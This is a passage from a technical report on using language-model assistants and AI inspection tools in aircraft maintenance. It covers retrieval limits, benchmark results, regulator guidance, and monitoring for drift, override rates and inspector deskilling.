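None of these people should need agreement from whoever is responsible for keeping flights on time. An authority can also act quickly when it has to. On 11 April 2009, ten days after the loss of G-REDL, EASA issued an emergency directive on checks of the gearbox's magnetic detector, according to the Air Accidents Investigation Branch.

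Returning to a shorter inspection interval is harder if the airline has already given up the staff and hangar space for the extra inspections. If 60 aircraft are spread evenly through a nine-year inspection cycle and the airline goes back to six years, 20 of them are immediately overdue. Before extending the interval, the airline should agree with the authority on which aircraft it would inspect first, how quickly it could inspect the rest, and which ones would have to stop flying in the meantime.

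## Limiting language-model assistants for manuals and records

Finding the instructions for an inspection or repair can take a technician a long time. *Reducing Technician Search Burden* (Ha, Islam and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which technicians spent 20% to 40% of their time looking for information. Work on one connector in the Airbus A320's anti-skid system involved 62 sections of the manual and 11 other documents. Some technicians respond by starting a job without reading all the instructions.

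A language-model assistant could help, because a mechanic who can find the right page in seconds has less reason to skip it. But it could make things worse if the mechanic reads the assistant's answer and never opens the page.

### How an assistant finds and writes an answer

Most of these assistants use retrieval-augmented generation. The software searches a set of documents for passages that resemble the question, then passes them to a language model, which writes an answer.

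Ha and colleagues built an assistant for the Cessna 172, a small propeller aeroplane with a 961-page manual. Their software treats each page as an image, divides it into patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that represents its content. It does the same with each word of the question, then scores every page:

score = Σᵢ maxⱼ (qᵢ · pⱼ)

Here *qᵢ* is the embedding of word *i* in the question and *pⱼ* is the embedding of patch *j* on the page. Their product is larger when the two are closer in meaning. The formula takes the largest product for each word and adds these up to score the page. The five highest-scoring pages go to the language model, GPT-4.1.

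A page's retrieval score measures how closely it resembles the question, not whether it applies to the aircraft. If a manual has one procedure for serial numbers up to 500 and another, worded almost identically, for later aircraft, the two pages will score about the same, so the wrong one could easily come first. A superseded revision left in the index will also score about as well as the current one. There will always be five highest-scoring pages, even if the manual doesn't answer the question.

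The language model can then add errors of its own. It may merge steps from two of the pages into a procedure that appears in neither, or drop a warning when it shortens a passage. If the torque table isn't among the five pages, the model may supply a typical value from its training, which looks the same on the screen as a value from the manual.

Ha and colleagues asked a language-model assistant how to remove a radio antenna, and it failed at both retrieval and generation. The instructions were on page 337 of the file, but the software retrieved page 338, which has only a diagram, and four other wrong pages. The model then wrote a plausible five-step procedure that omitted the manual's first step, turning off the master switch. It also began with disconnecting the cable, but in the manual the mechanic unscrews the antenna and pulls it away to reach the connector. A mechanic would probably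 notice the wrong order, but nothing at the antenna would show that a step was missing.

The software also missed a caution about installing an avionics unit because it searches each page separately. The procedure began on page 333, and the caution was on page 336, after two figures. An assistant should therefore retrieve the whole maintenance task, not just the pages that score well in the search.

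A system can also prevent the model from writing the answer itself. In *SEBRAG*, Signé, Belkacem and colleagues (2025) had the model give only a document number and the positions of the answer's first and last words. Ordinary software then copied that passage from the document. In a test with 100 questions on a light-aircraft manual, they found that this controlled made-up content better than the usual method. They consider any remaining risk of made-up content unacceptable when the source is a certified manual.

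A model that copies its answers from the manual takes every torque value from there, but it can still copy the wrong passage or cut the right one short. In one test of this approach, a correct answer on how to clean a fuel strainer was just "with compressed air". A mechanic who saw only those words would miss any warning printed beside them.

### One fault message on one aircraft

*CAMB* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests for language models in airline maintenance, reproduces a manual entry for an autothrottle that won't arm. An autothrottle controls engine power automatically. One of the entry's maintenance messages, 22-31541, can mean that a flight control computer has detected a fault in the signal that keeps the autothrottle engaged.

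The entry also explains that the autothrottle will not arm without an outside air temperature. Aircraft with one type of temperature probe enter the value automatically, while on the others someone has to type it in.

Suppose a mechanic asks, "Autothrottle won't arm, message 22-31541, what do I check?" The assistant should first ask for the aircraft's registration and look up which probe that aircraft has. If the assistant assumes the wrong probe, it may tell the mechanic that the temperature entry is automatic when it isn't. The mechanic could then spend hours looking for a fault without checking whether anyone had entered a temperature.

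The table shows how far the mechanic could rely on each part of the answer.

| Part of the answer | How the mechanic may use it |
|---|---|
| Link to the manual task | Directly, after checking that the task covers this aircraft |
| Revision number | Directly, if it comes from the document-control system and not from the language model |
| Plain explanation of the message | As background, but not as a reason to replace a part |
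| Type of temperature probe | After checking the aircraft's configuration record or the probe itself |
| Earlier faults on this aircraft | As a lead, after reading the original entries |
| Test steps, their order and warnings | Only by reading them in the approved maintenance data |
| Torques, part numbers and electrical limits | Only by reading them in the approved maintenance data |
| A statement that the fault is fixed | Not at all, because only the approved test can show this |

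A mechanic can use an item from the assistant without checking it first if using it would expose a mistake. A link to the wrong system is obvious as soon as the page opens, but a bolt will usually tighten to the wrong torque with no sign of trouble. A link can still mislead if it opens a page for the right system on the wrong aircraft, so the screen should show the page's serial-number range next to the aircraft's serial number.

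### What the tests found

Ha and colleagues tested their Cessna assistant on 400 questions that another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had written from the manual. Two maintenance researchers and two certified technicians checked the questions and answers. The assistant ranked the right page first for 69% of the questions and in the top five for 93%. For questions about diagrams, those figures fell to 47% and 84%. For cautions and safety notes, the assistant left the right page out of the top five about once in 18 questions.

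These results may be better than mechanics would get in a hangar. The questions came from the manual, so they probably share more of its wording than a mechanic's would. Every question also had an answer in the manual, so the test doesn't show whether the assistant would refuse to answer a question the manual doesn't cover.

The written answers are harder to judge. On a sample of 100 questions, their average similarity to the correct answers was 87%, but this score measures how alike the wording is, not how many answers were right. For example, the assistant correctly gave a torque of 450 to 500 inch-pounds for a steel tube fitting, and that answer scored 87%. An answer with the wrong torque would probably score nearly as well, because most of the words would still match.

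Zhang and colleagues tested language models on 7,969 multiple-choice questions, such as where on the aircraft a particular power-control component is installed. The models dated from September 2024 to July 2025 and included Claude Opus 4, DeepSeek-R1 and several versions of Qwen3. Those with complete results got between 31% and 43% of the questions wrong. All the models had to answer without a manual, so the test is better evidence against relying on a model's memory than against having it look up answers in a manual. Newer models would probably do better.

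The best model overall got 82% right on the A320's mechanical systems but only 54% on the Hawker 800XP, a business jet. An organisation should therefore approve an assistant for named aircraft types, as it would approve an image tool for named structures.

In another of their tests, models had to decide whether a fault description matched an entry in the manual, and they scored between 42% and 87%. Three-quarters of the pairs did not match, so a program that always answered "no match" would score 75%. Eight of the 13 model versions scored lower. Another language model marked the answers to 202 open questions about maintenance, and the best score was 62 out of 100.

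In *Pre-Flight*, Brooker and Hughes (2026) tested models on 300 multiple-choice questions about airport ground operations, aviation regulations and general aviation knowledge, and found that the models were still substantially less reliable than experts. The questions don't test whether a model can follow a maintenance manual.

### The claim of 16 hours cut to 20 minutes

The US company webAI sells an assistant that runs on an iPad without a network connection. According to Maintworld's *AI Cuts Aircraft Engine-Change Manual Searches From 16 Hours to 20 Minutes*, webAI says the assistant cut search time by this much during one engine change at an unnamed European regional maintenance operation. The manuals ran to about 34,000 pages, and the assistant showed the source page with each answer. Nobody has independently verified the result.

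On its website, webAI says search time fell from "up to" 16 hours to "as little as" 20 minutes, which compares the longest search time with the shortest. webAI's *The Future of Frontline Work in Aviation* reports that engineers made 37 trips to the documentation, each lasting about 15 minutes. That comes to just over nine hours, not 16.

Some of the time saved must also come from having the manual at the aircraft, since the engineers no longer had to walk to it. An ordinary tablet with a searchable copy would save them the same walk, so a fair trial would compare the assistant with such a tablet.

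Twenty minutes over 37 searches is about 32 seconds each. That may be enough to find a page, but rarely enough to read a procedure and its warnings. Either the 20 minutes excludes reading time or the engineers were reading very little.

webAI also reports 88.9% accuracy on 166 questions about US Air Force technical manuals, in a test that it describes as independently validated. No whole number of correct answers out of 166 gives 88.9%, so the score presumably includes partial credit or averages several runs. At that accuracy, an engineer who asked 37 questions would get about four wrong or incomplete answers.

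A large saving in search time is plausible. Ha and colleagues didn't time any technicians in their own study, but they cite a project by Jo that reported a 98% reduction. The headline figure from webAI doesn't measure whether engineers opened the source pages, how many wrong answers they acted on, whether the work got better or worse, or how long the whole job took. Since webAI puts the original search at up to a fifth of the job, even eliminating it would shorten the engine change by at most a fifth.

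### Strict lookup or diagnostic suggestions

An organisation can limit the assistant to finding approved text, or let it also suggest what might be wrong with the aircraft. On EASA's scale, lookup would probably be Level 1A, and suggestions would be Level 1B because they support the mechanic's choice.

Using an assistant for lookup is easier to defend because testers can check whether it found the right passage. In *FL Technics CEO on Why AI Can't Replace Human Engineers* (Ahmad, 2026), Žilvinas Lapinskas, the head of a large maintenance company, says that AI can only help by providing documentation and information. The article also describes interest in tools that suggest likely causes while a person still makes the diagnosis and signs off.

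But lookup is of limited use to a mechanic who doesn't know what to look up. In one case described by Zhang and colleagues, an aircraft's weather radar showed storms in clear skies. Mechanics replaced the control panel and transceiver, then the antenna and its drive unit, but the radar was still failing nine days after the first report. When they moved the transceiver to another aircraft, the fault went with it. An assistant that could compare the problem with earlier cases might have suggested that check sooner.

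Language models were not very good at troubleshooting in mid-2025. When Zhang and colleagues tested them on 50 real cases, the best score was 58 out of 100. Suggesting a wrong cause often only wastes time, because the approved test won't confirm it. Omitting the real cause can be worse, since a mechanic may settle on a listed cause that explains the symptoms and stop looking.

*Evidence-Driven Reasoning for Industrial Maintenance Using Heterogeneous Data* (2026) describes a system designed to make suggestions safer by using fixed rules to block conclusions the evidence doesn't support. The paper reports that the system operated reliably in industrial use, but aircraft maintenance would need its own trial.

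*Evidence-Grounded Decision Support for Aircraft Line Maintenance* (2026) applies conformal prediction to 4,430 US reports of aircraft defects. This method gives a list of possible answers that is long enough to include the right one at a chosen rate, such as 95%. A vague defect report produces a longer list, so the mechanic can tell that the software has little information to work with. But the 95% is an average over all reports, and it holds only if new reports resemble the old ones.

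Some suggestions go beyond the manual. *Beyond Maintenance Manual Multimodal RAG* (2026) proposes an assistant that recommends hand tools and special tools for a task. Manuals often leave out common tools, so the assistant could help an inexperienced mechanic choose a socket. But the wrong tool can damage the aircraft, so if the manufacturer specifies a tool, the mechanic should get its name from the approved data.

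*Transforming Aircraft MRO with Agentic AI and Context Engineering* describes software agents that interpret repair manuals and evaluate the severity of damage. An inspector should judge the severity from the approved data, because a wrong answer could leave dangerous damage unrepaired.

Organisations should first use the assistant only for lookup. Once that has proved reliable, they could add suggestions. Each suggestion must link to an approved test, and may add a check but never remove one. Mechanics should write down their own idea of the cause before they see the suggestions, for the same reason that inspectors should judge an image before they see the tool's marks.

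### What regulators have said

FAA Notice N 1370.52, *Use of Generative AI Tools and Services* (2025), covers the agency's own employees and contractors, not repair stations or airlines. It bars them from citing AI output as direct evidence or authority for a decision, and requires a person to review all output for validity, accuracy and completeness. It also warns that language models often give no sign when an answer is wrong. The notice took effect on 23 March 2025 and had a cancellation date of 23 March 2026.

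In July, the FAA's parent department, DOT (2026), issued a policy on its own use of AI, which doesn't govern maintenance companies. The FAA has also drafted new guidance, AC 120-78B, on electronic signatures, records and manuals, a subject more closely related to maintenance work. ARSA, the US repair-station association, has commented on the draft.

Neither the FAA nor EASA appears to have issued requirements specifically for language models in maintenance. Mechanics must still follow approved maintenance data, however they find it. The FAA notice's ban on citing AI output as authority would also be a good rule for maintenance organizations, whose work cards should cite the manual task rather than the assistant's answer.

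### Limits an organisation can test

The table lists suggested limits for a lookup assistant, with illustrative test sizes. As in the defect trials described earlier, passing all 59 tests supports a failure rate of no more than 5%, but only for questions like those in the test.

| Limit | Test before use |
|---|---|
| Answer only from controlled documents that apply to this aircraft | Testers ask 59 questions on which similar aircraft have different procedures. All 59 answers use the right one |
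| Use only the current revision | Testers issue a new revision without updating the index. The assistant stops answering from that manual |
| Show the source passage, its revision and the whole task | Testers choose tasks with warnings several pages from the relevant step. Every warning appears |
| Copy numbers from the source | Testers remove the torque table. The assistant gives no torque |
| Refuse when no document applies | Testers ask 59 questions that the manuals don't answer. The assistant refuses all 59 |
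| Keep a log | An auditor can reconstruct the question, aircraft, sources, answer and software version |

The tests also need many questions that the manuals do answer, because an assistant that refuses everything would pass the refusal test. Mechanics would soon stop using such an assistant, or ask a public chatbot on their phones.

Software should look up facts such as the aircraft's serial number, its installed equipment and the current revision of each manual in a database instead of searching for them in text. *Evaluating the Performance of RAG Methods for Conversational AI* (2025), a study of an airport information assistant, found invented content in about 10% of answers with ordinary retrieval, and less when the software turned questions into database queries. Maintenance data is more complex than flight information, but an aircraft's serial number is as easy to store in a database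 as flight information is.

Maintenance records need stricter limits than manual searches because a record is evidence of what somebody did. A language model asked to complete a work record may write what normally happens rather than what was done. If the manual gives a torque of 450 to 500 inch-pounds, the draft might read "tightened to 475 inch-pounds" even though the mechanic was called away before using the torque wrench. The invented value would hide the omission from the certifying engineer, whereas a blank field would have prompted someone to ask about it.

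The assistant may tidy the wording of facts a mechanic has entered, but it should leave every other field blank. Measurements should come from the person who took them or directly from the instrument. The software should show the mechanic's original words beside the draft and keep both. The assistant should not be able to sign, mark a step as complete or accept a whole page of entries at once. The signature button should stay inactive until the signer has opened every entry.

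Summaries of old records also need checking. *KEO* (2025), which describes a system that uses aviation maintenance records to answer questions, calls for human validation in all safety-critical uses. If a summary leaves out a repeated fault, the mechanic may treat the next occurrence as the first. Each summary should therefore link to every entry it covers and state the dates searched.

The organisation also has to decide how long to keep the assistant's log. DOT deletes its AI prompts and outputs after seven days, and requires staff to move anything that counts as a record into a records system. Seven days would be too short for a hangar, because a wrong answer may not be discovered until the next inspection. If the organisation kept the log for as long as its detailed maintenance records, it could trace the jobs that used a faulty answer.

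## Monitoring the tool and its users in service

A log is useful only if someone is responsible for examining it. A tool that passed every test before introduction can still get worse, because paints, cameras and inspectors' habits change. In its September 2026 conference paper, EASA suggested that authorities first ask applicants how they will monitor a tool after introduction, and then discuss detailed approval routes.

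### Who watches, and how soon

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, propose at least three layers of human oversight:

- **Real-time oversight** deals with single outputs before they cause harm. An inspector who rejects a false mark on a rudder is doing this.
- **Systemic oversight** looks across many jobs, often over days or weeks, and changes the tool, the procedure or the training. An engineering manager might notice that the tool has started to miss wet cells under one type of paint.
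- **Compliance oversight** enforces legal and contractual duties. A quality auditor might insist on test results that the supplier promised and never delivered.

People in every layer of oversight monitor, assess the risk, decide and intervene, and one person can work in more than one layer. An inspector can't recognise a trend from one image, and a manager's monthly figures arrive too late to help with tonight's aircraft, so inspectors need a quick way to pass a suspicion to the manager.

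When Gaube and colleagues applied the framework to hiring, they found a risk that two designated overseers would each leave a problem to the other. A maintenance organisation should therefore make one person responsible for each measure it tracks. The researchers also tried the framework on air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. It helped to expose gaps in the plans, but they didn't test whether it reduced harm.

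In its concept paper, EASA wants the user organisation to monitor the system as part of its own safety management, and the applicant for approval to check that the system still performs as designed. In maintenance, these will usually be two companies. The maintenance company has the images and the records of what mechanics found when they opened the structure, while the supplier has the training data. The contract should require each company to share the data the other needs, in a form that people can read.

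### What to measure

EASA wants applicants to define metrics, target values, thresholds and evaluation periods in advance. It suggests a method for aircraft designs but says other domains still need specific guidance, so a maintenance organisation has to choose its own figures. The table separates the tool's accuracy, the conditions it operates in and how people use it.

| Subject | Measure | Data source | How it can mislead |
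|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Late-found misses = defects missed at the time and found later ÷ all defects now known to have been present | Later inspections, repairs and stored images | Undiscovered defects don't count, and results can arrive years late |
| Conditions | Share outside limits = images outside the operating limits ÷ all images taken | Image-quality monitor, timers and part labels | It can't register a change that nobody wrote a limit for |
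| Use | Agreement rate = inspector's verdicts that match the tool's ÷ all verdicts | Inspection log | Most areas are sound, so it can be high even when both miss every defect |
| Use | Override rate = tool results the inspector changed ÷ tool results reviewed | Inspection log | It falls if the tool improves or if inspectors stop checking |
| Use | Review time = median seconds per photograph | Screen timestamps | An open photograph may have nobody looking at it |
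| Use | Planted-defect catch rate = planted defects found ÷ planted defects shown | Test log | Inspectors may recognise the tests, or the tests may be easier than real damage |

The agreement rate measures how often two separate readings match only if the inspector gives a verdict before seeing the tool's marks. If the marks are already on the screen, the rate is just 100% minus the override rate.

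Agreement between the inspectors and the tool is more informative when it excludes areas that both passed. In the earlier example, the inspectors found 80 defects and the tool found 90, including 75 that the inspectors also found. They agreed on 75 of the 95 areas where at least one found damage, or 79%. Their agreement over thousands of mostly sound areas would be close to 100%.

The organisation should also report review times separately for marked and unmarked photographs. An inspector who spends 5 seconds on each of 560 unmarked photographs and 380 seconds on each of 40 marked ones averages 30 seconds per photograph, which is what the procedure expects. The median would be 5 seconds, which better represents most of the reviews but doesn't show the time spent on marked photographs. Even with separate figures, a short review time can reflect skill as well as haste.

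Late-found misses are the most direct evidence of accuracy and the slowest to arrive. If staff inspect an area every six years, a defect missed in 2026 may not be found until 2032. An engineer also has to look at the stored image to decide whether the defect was visible at the time of the earlier inspection or developed later. The number of misses found tends to rise when people search harder, so a high number may partly reflect thorough inspection.

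### When overrides fall from 8% to 2%

Suppose inspectors overrode 8% of the tool's results in January and 2% in June. The override rate depends on both the tool and the inspectors:

override rate = e × c + (1 − e) × w

Here *e* is the share of the tool's results that are wrong, *c* is the share of those errors that inspectors catch, and *w* is the share of correct results that inspectors wrongly change. For simplicity, take *w* as zero and suppose that in January 8% of the tool's results were wrong and inspectors caught every error.

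By June, the tool might be wrong only 2% of the time, with inspectors still catching every error (2% × 100%). Or it might still be wrong 8% of the time, with inspectors catching only a quarter of its errors (8% × 25%). In both cases the log shows that inspectors caught errors in 2% of results, but in the second, 60 wrong results in every 1,000 get through.

The organisation can tell these apart with a planted test, because it knows the right answers and can measure *c* directly. If inspectors still catch nearly all the planted errors, the tool has probably improved or the work has become easier. If they catch only a quarter, they are letting errors through. The organisation should plant both false marks and missed defects and count them separately, because inspectors may go on rejecting obvious false marks after they have stopped searching the unmarked areas.

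Inspectors may have a low catch rate for reasons other than carelessness. A manager may have cut the time for the task, or a display update may have made it harder to add a finding. Gaube and colleagues warn that productivity targets can reward people for accepting AI output quickly.

### A planted-defect test

Suppose the organisation adds 20 photographs of real defects that the tool wrongly passed to an inspector's normal work over a month. It sets an alarm at five or more misses. If the inspector has an independent chance *m* of missing each one, the chance of an alarm is:

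P(alarm) = 1 − Σₖ₌₀⁴ C(20, k) × mᵏ × (1 − m)²⁰⁻ᵏ

C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* photographs from 20. For an inspector who catches 90%, *m* is 0.1, and the chances of zero, one, two, three and four misses are about 12%, 27%, 29%, 19% and 9%. These add up to 96%, so the inspector triggers the alarm about 4% of the time. An inspector who catches 70% triggers it about 76% of the time.

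The test is less likely to flag an inspector whose catch rate is between 70% and 90%. One who catches 80% of the planted defects triggers the alarm only 37% of the time. Increasing the test to 40 planted defects, with an alarm at eight misses, raises the chance of flagging an inspector who catches 70% to 94%, while one who catches 90% still has about a 4% chance of triggering the alarm. The extra 20 photographs take ten minutes at 30 seconds each.

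False alarms also become more likely as more inspectors are tested. If ten inspectors all catch 90% and each takes the 20-photograph test once, there is about a 36% chance that at least one of them triggers the alarm. The first response should therefore be a second test with different photographs. A 90% inspector has about a 0.2% chance of triggering the alarm on both tests, but a 70% inspector has a 42% chance of passing at least one of them, so a pass on the second test shouldn't erase the first result.

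All these figures hold only if the photographs are similarly difficult from one test to the next. If June's planted defects are fainter than January's, the catch rate will fall even if the inspectors haven't changed.

### Drift after a new paint, camera or repair

Drift is a change in a tool's data or operating conditions that makes its test results an unreliable guide to its performance. A frozen model can't adapt to drift, so people have to notice it. Adelard acknowledges that a model that keeps learning could suit work where the data change slowly, but its developers would have to show that every possible change in its behaviour was safe, which is probably infeasible in most cases.

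A new paint is one of the hardest cases. Suppose the tool finds 95% of wet areas under the old paint and 60% under the new one, and the airline has repainted a tenth of its fleet. The overall detection rate falls only to 91.5%.

The organisation will see that the tool does worse under new paint only if it separates the results by paint. If the fleet has 100 wet areas in a year, the tool might miss four of the 90 under old paint and four of the ten under new paint. The total wouldn't look alarming, because a tool with an unchanged 5% miss rate would miss eight or more of 100 about 13% of the time. The same tool would miss four or more of ten only about 0.1% of the time.

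That may require records from several places. The airline knows which aircraft it has repainted, the hangar has the images, and the supplier knows which paints were in the training data. Gaube and colleagues note that monitoring gets worse when the relevant information is hidden, delayed or scattered across systems. The simplest precaution is for the airline to tell the maintenance organisation before changing a paint, so someone can photograph a wet test panel with the new coating.

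Cameras tend to cause sudden changes in the model's results. If new camera software sharpens every image, the results may change overnight, and checking the test piece at the start of the next shift will probably reveal the problem. The organisation should repeat the check after any camera repair or update.

Repairs increase the share of images that the rudder tool rejects, because its operating limits exclude repair patches and the fleet gains more patches as it ages. If that share rises from 3% to 12%, inspectors have four times as much fallback work. The tool is working correctly, but managers may want to widen the limits to save time, which requires new trial evidence.

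EASA wants systems to monitor the distribution of their inputs as well as their range. For example, cold hangars might account for 5% of the training images but 40% of this winter's images. All of these images could be within the temperature limit, but the tool would now often be used in the conditions for which its developers had the least evidence.

### Suspending the tool and tracing its work

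In a radiology example from Gaube and colleagues, a radiologist corrects one wrong report, while the clinical lead suspends the AI for the affected conditions, tells the hospital's digital health team and reports the problem to the vendor. A maintenance organization can similarly suspend a tool for one type of paint or structure and keep using it on others.

An inspector can already stop using the tool on one aircraft, but a shift supervisor should be able to suspend it throughout the hangar at any hour without waiting for a manager. The named engineering manager can then extend or narrow the suspension, but should need the safety manager's agreement to lift it. The organisation should write down the events that trigger an immediate suspension, such as a failed test piece or a confirmed missed defect in critical structure.

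The next job is to find the aircraft already released on the tool's output. Suppose an engineer discovers in June that the tool often misses water under a paint introduced in March. The search has to start with the first repainted aircraft, because no earlier check covered that paint. The log lists 240 rudder inspections since then, and according to the airline's records, 60 of those rudders had the new paint.

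If 2% of rudders contain water and the tool misses 40% of those under the new paint, each repainted rudder has a 0.8% chance of a missed defect. Across 60 rudders, the chance of at least one missed defect is about 38%. This assumes the inspectors relied on the tool. If they read every image first, the risk is probably lower, though the paint may have hidden the water from them too.

Staff can quickly reread the stored images to set priorities. But if the paint reduces contrast, a clean second reading is weak evidence, and the rudders need inspection by another method. The maintenance organisation should give the airworthiness management organisation the list of aircraft straight away. That organisation can then decide, with the manufacturer's advice, which aircraft must stop flying and which can wait.

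Tracing also depends on how long the organisation keeps its records. If it keeps them only for the required three years, a miss in an area inspected every six years may be found only after they have been discarded. The organisation should keep the images, software version and threshold at least until someone has inspected the same area again.

### Reporting occurrences

European occurrence-reporting law, Regulation (EU) No 376/2014, already covers a dangerous defect that an AI tool missed. An organisation must report any occurrence in the mandatory categories to its aviation authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of it. These categories include serious structural damage found during maintenance. The maintenance regulation also requires a Part-145 organisation to tell the design approval holder and whoever manages the aircraft's airworthiness about any condition that could endanger the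 aircraft.

The supplier of an inspection tool is usually neither of these, so it could be the last to hear. Other hangars using the same version have the same blind spot and depend on the supplier to warn them. The contract should require the hangar and the supplier to report problems to each other. EASA also wants organisations to set up a process for suppliers, workers and users to report vulnerabilities, risks or bias in an AI system.

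A useful report records whether the tool missed a defect, the inspector rejected a correct mark, or the tool accepted an image outside the operating limits. These problems have different remedies, so "inspection error" is too broad a label. The report should also include the software version, the threshold and the original image.

Organisations should also report near misses internally. If an inspector finds a large crack before seeing the tool's output, and the tool then fails to mark it, the aircraft is safe, but the same failure could matter in a hangar where people rely on the tool more.

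### When an update needs new evidence

The amount of evidence required for a change to the tool should depend on what the change could affect. The table gives a suggested minimum for the rudder tool.

| Change | Evidence before use |
|---|---|
| Wording or layout of the final report | Replay of stored reference images, with identical results |
| Score threshold | New detection and false-alarm rates from trial images |
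| Display, or the order in which inspectors see results | Repeat of the affected tests with inspectors |
| Camera, heater or image-processing software | Images of the same defects from the old and new equipment |
| Retrained model | New blind trial, and a comparison of both versions on the same defects |
| New structure, material, coating or defect type | Trial for the new condition |

Comparing the old and new versions on the same defects can reveal new failures even when the average detection rate is unchanged. For example, each version might find 95 of 100 defects, but the new one might find the five that the old one missed and miss five others. Inspectors' experience with the old version won't have prepared them for those new misses.

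Each blind trial also needs new defects, because developers learn from every round which images caused trouble. The old images are still good for checking that a small update changed nothing.

Delaying a security fix can be risky because, as EASA warns, an AI application's protection may degrade faster than that of standard aviation technology. Installing an untested version is also risky, so the organisation could replay the reference images the same day and switch to the fallback method if any result changes.

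### Training and the loss of manual skill

Suspending the tool is a safe option only if inspectors can still work without it. Regular use of the tool may weaken that ability.

Some of the most direct evidence comes from medicine. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after four Polish centres introduced an AI tool to help doctors find precancerous growths. Doctors found growths in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% afterwards.

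This was an observational study of 1,443 patients, so some of the fall may reflect a different mix of patients or a heavier workload. It also covered only months, and nobody has shown the same effect in aircraft inspectors. But the doctors were experienced, so maintenance organisations would be unwise to assume that their own experienced staff would not be affected.

Reading each image before seeing the tool's marks helps inspectors keep their skill, because they practise unaided inspection on every job. An organisation that lets them see the marks first should schedule regular work without the tool and test them on it. It should also count this practice separately from the six months of experience that certifying staff need in every two years, because someone could spend those six months reviewing the tool's marks and never read an image without it. Trainees should learn to inspect unaided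 before they use the tool, since they have no earlier skill to fall back on.

EASA wants training to reach top management, instructors, examiners and regulators as well as users. This is sensible, because a manager who thinks a low override rate proves the tool is accurate can do more damage than an inspector who has forgotten how to use one of its menus.

### Measuring people without punishing them

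Inspectors have good reasons to object to this measurement. The European Cockpit Association told Halldale that operational data from pilots must not be used to punish them or for commercial gain, and that its use should require their specific collective consent. Maintenance staff could reasonably ask for the same. Aviation professionals surveyed by EASA listed data protection and privacy among the risks of AI, according to Agence Europe's *EASA identifies several concerns among aviation professionals regarding introduction of AI*, though the survey was about AI in general.

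Ranking inspectors by override rate also encourages them to agree with the software, and ranking them by speed encourages them to spend less time looking.

Someone has to see each inspector's results, and it should be a training lead with no say over pay or discipline. Reporting only team results would protect individuals, but it could hide a serious problem. If nine inspectors catch 90% of planted defects and one catches 40%, the team's average is 85%, but the aircraft the tenth inspector checks are at much greater risk. The normal response to a low score should be a retest, a check of the display and working conditions, and then coaching. An inspector who keeps missing defects should stop doing that inspection alone until they improve.

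Under the just culture principle in Regulation 376/2014, employers may not penalise staff over occurrences they report, except for wilful misconduct or serious disregard of an obvious risk. This protection may not cover data that software collects automatically, such as viewing times and planted-test results, because nobody has reported it. The organisation should therefore agree equivalent protection with staff representatives before it switches the logging on. The agreement should state who can see named results (the supplier does not need the names to do its work), when they are deleted, and which conduct is not protected, such as signing for photographs that the inspector never opened.
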